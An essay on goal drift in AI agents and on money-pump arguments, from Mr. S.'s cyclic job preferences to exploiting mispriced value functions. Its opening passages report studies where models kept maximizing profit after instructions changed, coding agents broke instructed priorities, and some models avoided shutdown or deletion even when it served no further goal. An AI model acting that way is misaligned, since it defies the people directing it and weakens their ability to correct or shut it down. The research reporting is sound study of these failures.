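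They then replaced the model's side of the profit phase with meaningless strings. Drift rose with the number of such examples, and models that had drifted more before tended to drift more here too. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. A model that copies meaningless strings also can't buy or sell anything, so it gets a high drift score without pursuing profit.

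A test by Menon and colleagues is stronger evidence because it involves no subgoal. A model pursued profit as its only goal for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed its instructions to make low emissions the only goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept maximizing profit. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate". Profit had never been a means to another goal, so the models' persistence can't be explained by a means turning into an end.

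Ambiguous instructions explain some of the drift. Menon and colleagues added a sentence clarifying that the budget included money already invested. In a takeover test with outside pressure, this raised GPT-5 mini's adherence from imperfect to consistently perfect, but it made little difference to most other models. Ambiguity is also a weak explanation for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell high-emission stocks, because it was explicitly instructed to sell them.

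Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave GPT-5.5 three interchangeable groups of tools, only one of which worked at any time, and changed the working group without warning. After a change to a group that had never worked before, only 25% of the model's calls went to that group, though it still completed the task on 87% of turns. Much of this apparent persistence with old tools was a general tendency to try several tools at once, since only 52% of calls went to the working group even when it stayed the same. When Ye told the model to reuse whatever had worked last and switch after a failure, its score for choosing the right tools rose from 0.14 to 0.86.

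A model may also drift towards something it valued before the experiment began. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) told coding agents to put efficiency ahead of security, while comments in the code contained arguments for security. By step 9 of 12, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction in every run. It drifted far less when it was told to put security first and the comments contained arguments for efficiency.

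A similar leaning towards environmental goals could have affected the fund experiments. It can't fully explain the results for GPT-4o mini, which failed to switch properly from profit to low emissions in the first study and from low emissions to profit in the second.

Even recent models may fail because of incompetence. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 mazes, 35 of which had a switch and a gate. Neither model solved any of those 35. Of the other 15, GPT-6 Astra solved 11 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7. All the failures ended in a stall, and the paper attributes them to the models applying a familiar convention to an unfamiliar object. An observer who saw only the stall would learn little about what either model was trying to achieve.

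Arghal and colleagues tried to separate mistaken beliefs from wrong goals in GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a small network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity, then checked the model's moves against that picture. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model was often pursuing the correct goal with a mistaken picture of the grid. But the reconstruction was imperfect, and overall the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better. The researchers ran this check on ordinary navigation, so it doesn't show why the model picked up useless keys.

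*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) more directly removed the instrumental reason to avoid shutdown. Models played a game of several rounds in which their choices could lead to consequences such as oversight, shutdown or deletion. A model that avoids shutdown only to protect its later results has no reason to avoid it in the final round. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed in that round, and some Claude models became more averse to such consequences. These models' aversion was therefore not purely instrumental, at least within the game. Avoiding the consequences may have begun as a means and become an end during training, but training could equally have produced the aversion directly.

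Better evidence of intrinsification would be an agent that has shown it can do without a useless subgoal, yet keeps giving up some of its final goal for it after a fresh start with clear instructions. A simpler distinction is between goal drift and acceptable adaptation, such as a change of priorities after new intelligence arrives. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that testers still lack a standard way to tell these two apart.

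## Money pumps and what they show about preferences

Fetching a useless key wastes an agent's moves without necessarily benefiting anyone else, whereas in a money pump someone profits from the agent's mistake through a series of trades that it accepts one at a time. The classic pump exploits a preference cycle, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Wentworth's system that kept swapping a cookie, a carrot and a pizza may have had such a cycle, but that alone does not mean it would lose anything.

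### The price of a professorship

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) describes a Mr. S., whose head of department offers him a choice of three jobs: full professor at $5,000 (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) and assistant professor at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C because each time the higher rank outweighs the extra $500. But he prefers C to A because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

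Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the story with a dean who charges $20 for each change of contract, starting from the full professorship.

| Swap | Why Mr. S. accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | $1,000 more salary | $20 |
| C for B | higher rank for $500 less | $40 |
| B for A | higher rank for $500 less | $60 |

Mr. S. now has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer. His preferences are the same as before, so the dean can start again.

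The argument works only if Mr. S. is willing to give up something he would rather keep, however small, for each improvement. For a robot, this could be battery charge or points of its final score.

Preference cycles can come from comparisons that each look sensible. In another of Gustafsson's examples, someone can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, so they prefer less sugar in both cases. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefer three. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz constructs a cycle from 100 options and 100 criteria. Each option beats the one before it on 99 criteria, yet the first also beats the last on 99. An agent that always prefers the option that wins on an overwhelming majority of its criteria will therefore have cyclic preferences.

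### From bets to trades

The story of Mr. S. is about preferences, but an older argument uses the loss of money to test beliefs. In an essay written in 1926 and published in 1931, Frank Ramsey argued that a clever bettor can win for certain against anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. Whoever sells them both bets collects $1.20 and pays out $1, whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

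Davidson and colleagues credit the story to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In their version, Mr. S. pays $25 twice, and the story ends as the head of department proposes a third change. Their main argument, though, is that a rational agent chooses an option to which it prefers no other. Mr. S. has no such option, because whichever job he takes, he would rather have one of the others. Gustafsson doubts that they meant to demonstrate a sure loss, and traces the term "money pump" to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

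The argument people now draw from the story has four premises:

1. Mr. S. really has the three preferences.
2. He acts on each of them singly, without considering what comes next.
3. He keeps the same preferences throughout.
4. A sure loss of this kind shows that his preferences are irrational.

### Whether the agent has a cycle at all

Choices alone can't establish that somebody's preferences are cyclic. Mr. S. chooses at different times, so each choice may come from a momentary ranking that is consistent. Davidson and colleagues therefore favor treating a preference as a lasting disposition, for which choices are evidence. If they learned that Mr. S. had changed his mind about A and C after his first two choices, they would reconsider their verdict.

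An apparent cycle can also disappear when someone describes the options more carefully. Gustafsson discusses a person who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. This person may think it cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when the alternative is Rome. Staying at home rather than mountaineering and staying at home rather than visiting Rome are then different options, so the preferences don't form a cycle.

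Anyone could explain away any cycle by distinguishing outcomes finely enough, just as any behaviour maximizes some utility function over whole histories. To prevent this, Gustafsson counts two outcomes as different only if a rational person could care about the difference. Cowardice passes this test. Gustafsson accepts that the argument is then no longer purely formal, because it relies on a judgment about what people can reasonably care about.

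### Seeing the trades coming

Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that Mr. S. need not consider each offer in isolation. If he knows what the dean is planning, he can refuse. If he doesn't, his loss may only show that the dean is better informed.

Suppose the dean will make the three offers in the table and stop as soon as Mr. S. refuses one. Mr. S. can reason by backward induction, starting with his last decision. He would accept the third offer, because he prefers A with $60 paid to B with $40 paid. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead to A with $60 paid, so he would refuse it and keep C with $20 paid, which he prefers. He also prefers C with $20 paid to A with nothing paid, so he accepts the first offer and stops there.

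Many philosophers thought this disposed of the money pump, until Rabinowicz found one that works on agents with foresight. In his version, the dean makes three offers whatever happens and repeats any offer that Mr. S. refuses. Mr. S. will accept the last offer because no more are coming. He can predict this when he considers the second offer, and since refusing it would only leave him one swap further back in the cycle, he will accept it too. At the first offer, he is therefore choosing between three swaps, which leave him with A after paying $60, and two swaps, which leave him with B after paying $40. He prefers the first outcome, so he accepts all three offers, knowing that he will pay $60 to end up with the A he started with.

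However, backward induction requires Mr. S. to trust his own future rationality even at points he could reach only by choosing irrationally. If he had already refused an offer that he should have accepted, he might reasonably doubt his predictions about himself. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem by asking for the payment first. In their pump, accepting any offer ends the dealings.

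| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: swap A for C | C | A | C |
| Second: swap A for B | B | C, at the third offer | B |
| First: pay $20 and keep A | A, minus $20 | B, at the second offer | A, minus $20 |

Mr. S. pays $20 for contract A, which he already has. If refusing the first offer were rational, he would still trust his own rationality at the second offer, where he would take B. But he prefers A minus $20 to B, so refusing the first offer can't have been rational. This argument doesn't depend on what he would believe after a mistake.

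The payment can also be much larger. If one cent never reverses any of Mr. S.'s preferences, the dean can plan about 100 million offers, each a cent cheaper than the one before. By the same reasoning, Mr. S. accepts the first and pays just over $1,000,000 to keep his job, so the dean never has to make the others.

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the agent in Gustafsson's argument seems to treat its current choice as its last. That is true of the original pump, but in the version with the payment first, Mr. S. considers every offer before he answers the dean, and doing so leads him to pay.

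### Sticking to a plan

Mr. S. could instead consider the whole series of offers, decide to keep contract A, and refuse them all. Edward McClennen calls this resolute choice. As Rabinowicz describes it, a resolute agent picks a plan with an acceptable outcome and follows it, and the commitment changes what the agent wants later. By the time the dean offers contract C, Mr. S. no longer prefers it to A.

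*Money-Pump Arguments* rejects six versions of this defence. If Mr. S. still prefers C when the dean offers it, he can refuse only by acting against his own preference. If the plan has changed his preferences, he has escaped by giving up his cyclic preferences, which suggests that something was wrong with them. If the plan makes him unable to accept, then he could bind himself in advance, an option that wasn't part of the original problem. The dean could also add that option and make it too expensive to use.

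Rabinowicz has more sympathy for the resolute agent, who still has to make every decision along the way and so hasn't changed the problem. But he regards resoluteness as a form of self-control that people have in varying degrees, not as a requirement of rationality. Resoluteness also requires a plan worth adopting. Some agents with cyclic preferences can still find an acceptable option when they consider all the options together. But if Mr. S. finds every contract unacceptable because he would rather have another, he has no such plan to stick to.

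These arguments are about what rationality permits. With an artificial agent, it also matters whether the agent actually follows its plans. If its designers have built it to keep its commitments, proving that keeping them is irrational doesn't help anyone exploit it.

Mr. S. could also escape the pump by caring about how he reaches an outcome. He may prefer A minus $20 to B, but prefer B to "A minus $20 when I could have kept A for nothing". Gustafsson replies that once Mr. S. can no longer get the free contract, it is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect his choice. In the pump where the payment comes first, nothing is sunk yet when Mr. S. has to decide, but he can already predict that he won't end up with A for free. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to mind exploitation for its own sake, but not to mind cowardice. This is the least convincing of the replies, because many people hate being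 cheated, apart from the money they lose, and it isn't obvious that they are confused.

### Whether a sure loss proves irrationality

Rabinowicz accepts that cyclic preferences are open to exploitation but denies that this alone makes them irrational. He argues by analogy with a person who distrusts their own future judgment.

Suppose someone has good reason to think that a brainwashing may leave them too sceptical about some claim. They see a 1 in 5 chance that tomorrow they will give the claim a probability of 1/2, and they think that in that case its probability should really be 3/4. Today a bookmaker sells them two bets at prices they consider fair:

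- For $1, a bet that pays $5 if tomorrow's probability is 1/2.
- For $15, a bet that pays $20 if the claim is true, with a refund unless tomorrow's probability is 1/2.

If tomorrow's probability is 1/2, the bookmaker buys back the second bet for $10, which the person by then also considers fair. The person gains $4 on the first bet and loses $5 on the second. If tomorrow's probability is not 1/2, they lose the $1 they paid for the first bet and get back the $15 they paid for the second. They lose $1 either way, even though their distrust of tomorrow's judgment may be entirely justified. Knowing the scheme doesn't help if the bookmaker will make tomorrow's offer regardless and adds a tiny bonus to each bet, because refusing today's bets would only forfeit the bonuses.

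Rabinowicz concedes that the analogy isn't perfect, because Mr. S. doesn't expect his judgment to get worse. A second comparison is with a couple who share their money. Of three things they could own, the wife ranks *y* first, *x* second and *z* last, while the husband would rather have *z* than *y*. A dealer swaps *x* for *y* with the wife, *y* for *z* with the husband and *z* for *x* with the wife, and charges a fee each time. The couple lose money although neither has cyclic preferences. They would do well to coordinate, but neither is irrational for failing to control the other. Rabinowicz thinks much the same is true of a person's decisions at different times.

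Gustafsson's view is stricter. He holds that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck, so preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force a person to pay for something they could have kept for free in any possible situation, however unlikely. This principle makes the argument general, but it also means that the argument can't be used to predict losses. An agent with cyclic preferences may lose nothing if it never meets anyone like the dean.

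### Preferences with gaps

Mr. S. has a preference between any two of the contracts, but other agents may be unable to compare some of their options. Such agents violate completeness, the condition that for any two options, an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Money pumps have much less force against these agents.

A gap in someone's preferences is different from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and an orange will choose the apple if it comes with a cent. Someone who can't compare them may still have no preference, since a cent is too small to settle the matter. Davidson and colleagues had doubts about completeness. They asked whether it makes sense to wonder if the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*, and limited their axiom to sets of options that the agent can compare. Gustafsson thinks completeness demands less than it seems to. An agent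 doesn't need to store a ranking of every pair of options, just as a calculator doesn't store every sum. It only needs a method for ranking two options when they come up.

Completeness matters in AI safety because writers there often appeal to "coherence theorems". These are supposed to prove that an agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility, or else be liable to choose something worse, by its own standards, than another option it had. Critics have pointed out that none of the theorems usually cited proves this:

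- John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness. Leonard Savage's theorem is similar but also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Neither theorem mentions losses.
- Dutch book theorems do concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs and not its preferences.
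- The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than another policy in some circumstances and better in none. It assumes from the start that preferences are complete.

Money-pump arguments are meant to give the missing reason to accept the axioms. They aren't theorems, though, and their conclusions are no more secure than their premises.

The simplest money pump for gaps in an agent's preferences starts with an agent that has an apple. A dealer offers to swap the apple for an orange, and then the orange for an apple minus one cent. The agent can't compare the orange with either, so it may accept both swaps and end up a cent poorer. It can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. It turned down the apple when it took the orange, so it refuses the apple minus a cent and keeps the orange.

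Following this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that it knows the coming offers, reasons backward from them, and has strict preferences that are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z). Suppose the agent has passed up A, and the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. If the only alternative, C, were worse than B, then by transitivity C would also be worse than A, and an agent with foresight would have taken A.

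Gustafsson's main argument for completeness uses a longer pump, which he published before critics of coherence theorems proposed the rule. The agent again starts with an apple, and the dealings end as soon as it accepts an offer.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | What may happen if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | apple, minus 1 cent | apple minus 2 cents, or orange |
| Second | apple, minus 2 cents | orange |
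| Third | orange | apple, or orange minus 1 cent |
| Fourth | orange, minus 1 cent | apple |

At the fourth offer, the agent could accept or refuse. If it refuses the third, it might end up with an orange minus a cent, which is worse than the orange, and it can't end up with anything it prefers to the orange. So a cautious agent accepts the third offer. By the same reasoning, it accepts the first, and pays a cent for an apple it already had.

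The rule stops this pump too. An agent that has turned down the apple minus one cent will refuse the apple minus two cents, and one that has turned down the orange will refuse the orange minus one cent. The agent can then safely refuse the first offer, because it will end up with the apple or the orange without paying anything.

Gustafsson considers a similar rule, under which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to deviate, and grants that the argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this. He again replies that passed-up options are sunk costs. At the fourth offer the orange is gone, so it shouldn't affect a choice between the apple and the orange minus a cent. This may show that the agent is free to abandon the rule, but not that it will. If the question is how an artificial agent behaves, it is enough that the agent can follow the rule and loses nothing by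 doing so. The agent does have to remember what it turned down, however. It may also refuse a swap once and accept the same swap later, which will look inconsistent to anyone who doesn't know its history.

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the stronger forms of independence all rely on completeness. The argument against cycles doesn't, so Mr. S could still be exploited even if his other preferences had gaps. The argument for the weakest form of independence doesn't rely on completeness either. Under this form, an agent that prefers A to B must not also prefer a coin flip between B and C to a coin flip between A and C. Suppose an agent violates this condition and holds the flip between B and C. If the coin comes up B, a dealer will offer to exchange B for A, and the agent knows it would accept. Its flip is then effectively between A and C, which it likes less, so it pays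 the dealer a little to withdraw the offer.

### Avoiding losses and taking free gains

Wentworth has argued that many real systems, including markets, cannot be money-pumped yet have no utility function. To have one, a system must also never pass up a sure gain. Suppose a trader refuses to trade a mushroom for a pepper and also refuses to trade a pepper for two mushrooms. Nobody can pump this trader, but accepting both trades would have gained them a mushroom.

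A market in which every member has a veto has gaps in its preferences when treated as a single agent. Suppose somebody offers Alice and Bob two deals. In the first, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although together the deals would have left Alice two peppers better off and Bob no worse off. This is a gap in the market's preferences because Bob would still veto the second deal if it were slightly better for Alice.

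The reply to Wentworth is that competent traders would accept both deals, and Alice would give Bob a pepper so that each gained one. Even without side payments, both traders could expect to gain if they agreed in advance. If a coin flip decides which of them gains $1,000,000 while the other loses $1, both should promise to accept either result, since each gains almost $500,000 on average. Wentworth conceded some of this but maintained the claim about systems that exist today. Organs in a body don't negotiate side payments over energy, and the members of real markets often coordinate badly. Both sides agreed that many of these systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps.

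An agent with cyclic preferences can also miss a sure gain, as in a case from *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz, 2001). Mr. S. has contract A. The dean will offer him B for A, then C for B, then A with a bonus for C, stopping at the first refusal. Mr. S. would refuse the last offer, because he prefers C even to A with the bonus. Accepting C would therefore leave him with C, and he prefers B, so he would refuse C too. Accepting B would then leave him with B, and he prefers A, so he refuses the first offer. The dean makes no money, but Mr. S. keeps A without the bonus he could have had by accepting every offer.

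Passing up a sure gain can't always be a sign of irrationality, because some situations make it unavoidable. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a dealer makes an agent an endless series of offers, each for more money than the last. The agent may stop at any time and keep what it has, but if it accepts every offer, it must give everything back and pay a fee. Wherever it stops, it could have had more by accepting the next offer, so even an agent that simply prefers more money to less has to forgo something. Gustafsson therefore treats only exploitation, which is paying for what one could have kept for free, as proof of a fault in the preferences.

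By that standard, the robot that undervalued the key and settled for the tin was not exploited, because it paid nobody and nobody gained from its mistake.

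## How a mispriced subgoal can be turned into a money pump

But a trader could easily have profited from that robot's mistake. Suppose the trader picks up the key the robot left behind, opens the room, and offers to let the robot in for a fee before its last move. The robot values being in the room at 10 and being outside at 4, so it will pay any fee under 6. If the trader charges just under 6, the robot gets the parcel but loses almost 6 points, although it could have fetched the key and walked in for free.

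One wrong valuation was enough in this case. To find out when it is enough in general, assume that the robot will buy or sell any position at its stored value. The robot is indifferent at exactly that price, so a real trader would have to add a tiny bonus to each offer. A position is a situation together with the number of moves left, and whoever owns it makes the next move and collects the score at the end. Assume also that one coin is always worth one point of final score to the robot. The trades below are a derivation from these assumptions and the definition of a value function, not a published theorem.

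### Why one number per position cannot be cycled

With one move left, being in the room is worth 10 and being outside is worth 4, with or without the key. Suppose the robot's table wrongly lists the value of being outside with the key as 8. A trader could try to exploit this by moving the robot around a loop of three positions.

| Swap | The robot pays |
|---|---|
| Outside without the key → outside with the key | 8 − 4 = 4 |
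| Outside with the key → in the room | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| In the room → outside without the key | 4 − 10 = −6 |

The robot pays 4 and 2 and then receives 6, so the trader gains nothing. The wrong entry cancels out because it is added once and subtracted once. The same happens to every entry around any loop, so an agent that stores one number per position can't be money-pumped at a single moment, however wrong its numbers are.

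A money-pump cycle requires the agent to price each exchange separately. Suppose an agent will sell a key for 5 coins, give 2 batteries for a key, and buy a battery for 3 coins. A trader with 5 coins can buy a key, exchange it for 2 batteries, and sell those for 6 coins. This is arbitrage, a riskless profit from inconsistent prices. The trader can repeat it until the agent runs out of coins.

The three exchange rates multiply to 2 × 3 × 1/5 = 1.2, so each trip around the loop turns one coin into 1.2. Ellerman (1990), in *An Arbitrage Interpretation of Classical Optimization*, gives the general rule, which goes back to Cournot and Kirchhoff in the nineteenth century. A single list of prices can account for all the exchange rates if and only if the rates multiply to one around every loop. If the agent charged 6 coins for a key, the product would be one, and prices of 6 for a key, 3 for a battery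 and 1 for a coin would explain every rate. Ellerman assumes that trading is free and that every exchange also works in reverse, so a loop with a product below one can be run backwards for a profit.

An agent that values objects one at a time can easily end up with separate prices. Suppose either of two keys opens the door. The first key is worth 6 to the robot, and once it has that key, the second is worth nothing. A robot that has learned a fixed price of 6 per key will pay 12 for two. If it then uses its value table to price the pair, it will sell both for 10 − 4 = 6. It has lost 6 coins and has no keys, and the trader can repeat the process.

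*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) presents a method for ranking things such as films from incomplete comparisons, which can also measure how inconsistent a set of prices is. The method splits pairwise comparisons into a part that one score per item can explain and a part that runs in cycles. Suppose an agent pays 3 coins to swap A for B, pays 2 to swap B for C, and accepts 2 to swap C for A. The best-fitting scores are 0 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. Measured against these scores, the agent loses one coin on each swap, or 3 coins per loop.

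### Trading before and after a move

The trader can still exploit the wrong entry of 8 by waiting for the robot to move. The trader first charges the robot 8 coins for the position outside the room with the key and one move left. The robot's best move from there is to take the tin, which leaves it with a position it values at 4. The trader then buys this position back for 4 coins, so the robot has lost 4 coins and gained nothing.

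The trader can get the same profit by selling only the key. A robot outside the room without a key values its position at 4, so it will pay up to 4 coins for a key that would raise that value to 8. It then takes the tin, which it could have done without buying the key. After the last move, the robot's table is correct again and gives the key no value, so the trader can buy the key back for almost nothing and sell it again on the robot's next run.

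If the robot prices a position too low, the trader can exploit it by buying first and selling later. Suppose the robot has fetched the key on its first move and values this position at 5, although it values its best next position, in the room, at 10. The trader buys the position for 5, enters the room, and sells the new position to the robot for 10. The robot can now pick up the parcel, but it has paid a net 5 coins for a step it could have taken itself.

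This trade also doesn't require anyone to sell a whole position. The robot values having the key at 5 and not having it at 4, so it will sell the key for just over 1 coin. The trader uses the key to open the room and charges the robot just under 6 coins to be inside with one move left. The robot again gets the parcel and ends up about 5 coins poorer.

In both examples, the trader's profit equals the local gap. If a position's stored value is higher than that of its best next position, the trader sells before the move and buys after it. If it is lower, the trader buys before the move and sells after it. When a move brings a reward, the owner of the position collects it, and the calculation includes it, as the Bellman equation does.

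By backward induction, if the final values are correct, any wrong entry means there is a gap at that entry or a later one. Every wrong price therefore allows a profitable trade somewhere, though not always at the wrong price itself. For example, suppose a robot has a wrong entry of 3 for the key and recalculates its entry for the start from it. It stores 4 for the start, which leaves no gap there. But a trader could buy the starting position for 4, fetch the key, enter the room and sell for 10.

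A trader can exploit a gap less often than a preference cycle. The dean who exploited Mr. S. could start again as soon as Mr. S. had his old contract back. But a position with two moves left is gone once someone makes the next move, so the trader has to wait for another run of the task or find another robot with the same table.

### The same purchase by an agent with a different goal

If the robot's table has no gaps, nobody can make it lose value this way. The robot's total is its coins plus the stored value of the position it owns. A trade at stored values doesn't change this total, because the robot receives as much value as it gives up. Neither do the robot's own moves, because without gaps the best next position has the same stored value as the current one. At the end, the stored value is the final score, so the robot's coins plus its final score equal the total it started with.

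This argument resembles the converse Dutch book theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits to Lehman and Kemeny in 1955. If someone's betting odds obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those odds can guarantee a loss.

Neither argument depends on whether the agent's goal is good. The robot with swapped scores, 10 for the tin and 4 for the parcel, will trade a parcel and 6 coins for a tin. It breaks even by its own scoring, but its owner, who wanted the parcel, loses 6 coins and 6 points of score.

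An agent that treats a subgoal as an end is in the same position. Suppose a robot scores an extra 4 points for holding a key when the task ends, because its trainers rewarded keys. Being outside with the key and one move left is worth 8 to this robot, since it can finish with both the tin and the key. The entry of 8 is now correct, so there is no gap.

This robot will also pay 4 coins for a key it no longer has time to use. Someone watching the sale couldn't tell it apart from the robot with the wrong entry, but the two respond differently when the trader returns after the last move. The robot with the wrong entry will sell the key for almost nothing, while the robot that scores keys still asks for 4 coins. The robot that scores keys made a fair trade by its own standard, and only its owner is worse off.

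The same applies to the three-state agent that stays at a rewarded subgoal forever. If its values fit its proxy reward, no trader can pump it as measured by that reward. The possible faults therefore differ in how a trader can exploit them and in by whose standard the result is a loss.

| The agent's valuations | Trades that guarantee a loss | By whose standard |
|---|---|---|
| Separate exchange prices that don't add up around a loop | A cycle at a single moment, which can start again at once | The agent's own |
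| One number per position, with a local gap | A sale and a purchase on either side of a move, once per run | The agent's own |
| No gaps, but the wrong goal | None by the agent's own standard | Only that of whoever wanted the intended goal |

An agent can have several of these faults at once. For example, a robot that assigns a score to keys may also have learned their value inaccurately. A trader could then exploit the error, but not the preference for keys.

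### The same condition in financial markets

Financial economists use a very similar condition to decide whether prices allow arbitrage. According to *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, a market is essentially free of arbitrage exactly when some set of probabilities makes its prices a martingale, which is a quantity whose value today equals the probability-weighted average of its possible values tomorrow. These probabilities can differ from the real ones, as long as the same events are possible under both.

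*Policy Evaluation and Temporal-Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space* (Jia and Zhou, 2021) shows that the Bellman equation has the same form. For an agent with a fixed policy, the value of its current state plus all the rewards it has received so far is a martingale exactly when the value function satisfies the Bellman equation. In the robot's correct table, for example, every entry along the best route is 10. *The Fundamental Theorems of Prevision and Asset Pricing* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2006) similarly connects arbitrage with Bruno de Finetti's notion of coherent betting odds, which are odds that do not allow a Dutch book.

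The two conditions differ in which probabilities they allow. The Bellman equation uses the agent's own probabilities (or the true ones), while the market theorem accepts any that fit the prices. If the lock jams half the time, having the key with two moves left is worth 7, the average of 10 and 4. A robot that stores 8 in its table is off by 1. But 8 would be the right price if the lock worked two times out of three, so the price alone doesn't allow arbitrage.

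A trader who sells this position for 8 coins and buys back the result will gain 4 coins if the lock jams and lose 2 if it works. The average gain is 1 coin. Over 100 separate runs, the trader would expect to make 100 coins and would have less than a one in a thousand chance of losing money overall. This is still not a money pump by the strict definition, because the gain isn't certain.

The mispriced subgoal becomes a money pump if the robot will also bet on whether the lock works. Since the robot believes the lock works half the time, it should accept a 3-coin bet at even odds.

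| | Lock works | Lock jams |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's result from the position | −2 | +4 |
| Trader's result from a 3-coin bet that the lock works | +3 | −3 |
| Total | +1 | +1 |

The trader now makes 1 coin whatever happens. The robot has in effect put two prices on the same event, since its price for the position implies a chance of two thirds and its betting odds imply a half. The encyclopedia describes the same device in David Lewis's argument about people who plan to change their beliefs in the wrong way when they get new evidence. The bookmaker's trades work as they did in the brainwashing example, with a side bet to cover the case where the evidence doesn't arrive.

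Some pricing errors are so large that a trader can exploit them without a side bet. If a robot values having the key at 3 coins, it will sell its position for 3, even though the position leads to 10 coins if the lock works and 4 if it jams. The trader therefore makes either 7 coins or 1. No probability of the lock working could justify the robot's price, because the position is worth at least 4 either way.

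### What the trades require

Researchers have built systems in which programs sell each other control of the situation at every step, though most artificial agents never make such sales. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces the idea to John Holland's "bucket brigade" and Eric Baum's later Hayek machine. Many small programs bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, makes a move, collects any reward and then receives the next winner's bid. In equilibrium, each program has an incentive to bid the value function.

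A program that pays 8 for a position and can only produce one that sells for 4 loses 4, as the robot did. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of market to coordinate language-model agents, each with its own instructions and a fixed bid. Agents lose money when they lead the group into unproductive positions and accumulate it when others will pay for their work. On a set of mathematics problems, training raised one such group's accuracy from 15.9% to 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for the same model working alone without restrictions.

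Who bears the cost of a wrong price depends on the payment rules. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) studies a market in which the winning program pays only the second-highest bid, as in some auctions. If the previous winner still receives the highest bid, a program can bid far too much without paying that amount, and the positions that lead to its own become overpriced too, which the paper calls a market bubble. Chang and colleagues tested this market on a chain of six positions where only the right-hand end brought a reward. The program for moving left learned to outbid the program for moving right, which can leave the system going back and forth without reaching the end. Their best version gave each program a duplicate to compete with and gave the previous winner exactly what the current winner paid.

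Outside such a market, an agent can be exploited only if it meets a partner who notices the mispricing and takes the profitable side of the trade. The robot that pays 8 coins for a position worth 4 would also demand 8 coins to sell it, and a careless buyer would lose 4 coins to the robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about bets, where someone with inconsistent odds could equally be guaranteed a win.

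The trader doesn't need to know anything about the world that the robot doesn't. The prices of 8 and 4 are both in the robot's table, and the trader only has to know which position leads to which. To profit from a mistaken belief, however, the trader has to know something the robot doesn't. A robot that wrongly believes the lock is broken will sell its position with the key for 4, and a trader who knows the lock works can open the room and sell the robot a place inside for 10. The robot loses 6 coins, but it couldn't have found the error by checking its table against its own beliefs.

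The derivation also assumes that the robot relies on its table without looking ahead. If it had looked one move ahead before paying 8 for the position outside the room, it would have found that the best it could get was a tin, and it would have offered only 4.

However, looking a short way ahead doesn't always help. Suppose the only wrong entry is the 3 for having the key, and the robot prices every position by looking one move ahead. It prices having the key correctly at 10, because it sees the room. But it prices the starting position at 4, because the two entries it sees from there are 3 and 4. A trader can buy the starting position for 4, fetch the key and sell for 10. The starting position is now mispriced instead of the key, and the robot would have to look at least two moves ahead from there to see the room.

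The robot could instead correct its table after a loss. If it replaces the 8 with 4 the first time it ends up with only a tin, the trader can't repeat the trade. An agent that learns from its trades may therefore lose a little only once for each wrong entry, while one with a fixed table can lose the same amount on every run.

The robot also can't lose more than it has. A robot with 3 coins can't pay 8 for anything, and a robot whose final score doesn't depend on coins would have no reason to want them. A trader could still ask it for something else it valued, such as battery charge.

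### Losses without a trader

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent that makes inconsistent choices will do worse than it could have done, whether or not anyone profits. They are replying to the common objection that nobody will really try to money-pump an agent, and that the agent would notice and change its behaviour if somebody did. Their argument doesn't depend on trades or adversaries, because the world constantly presents an agent with choices.

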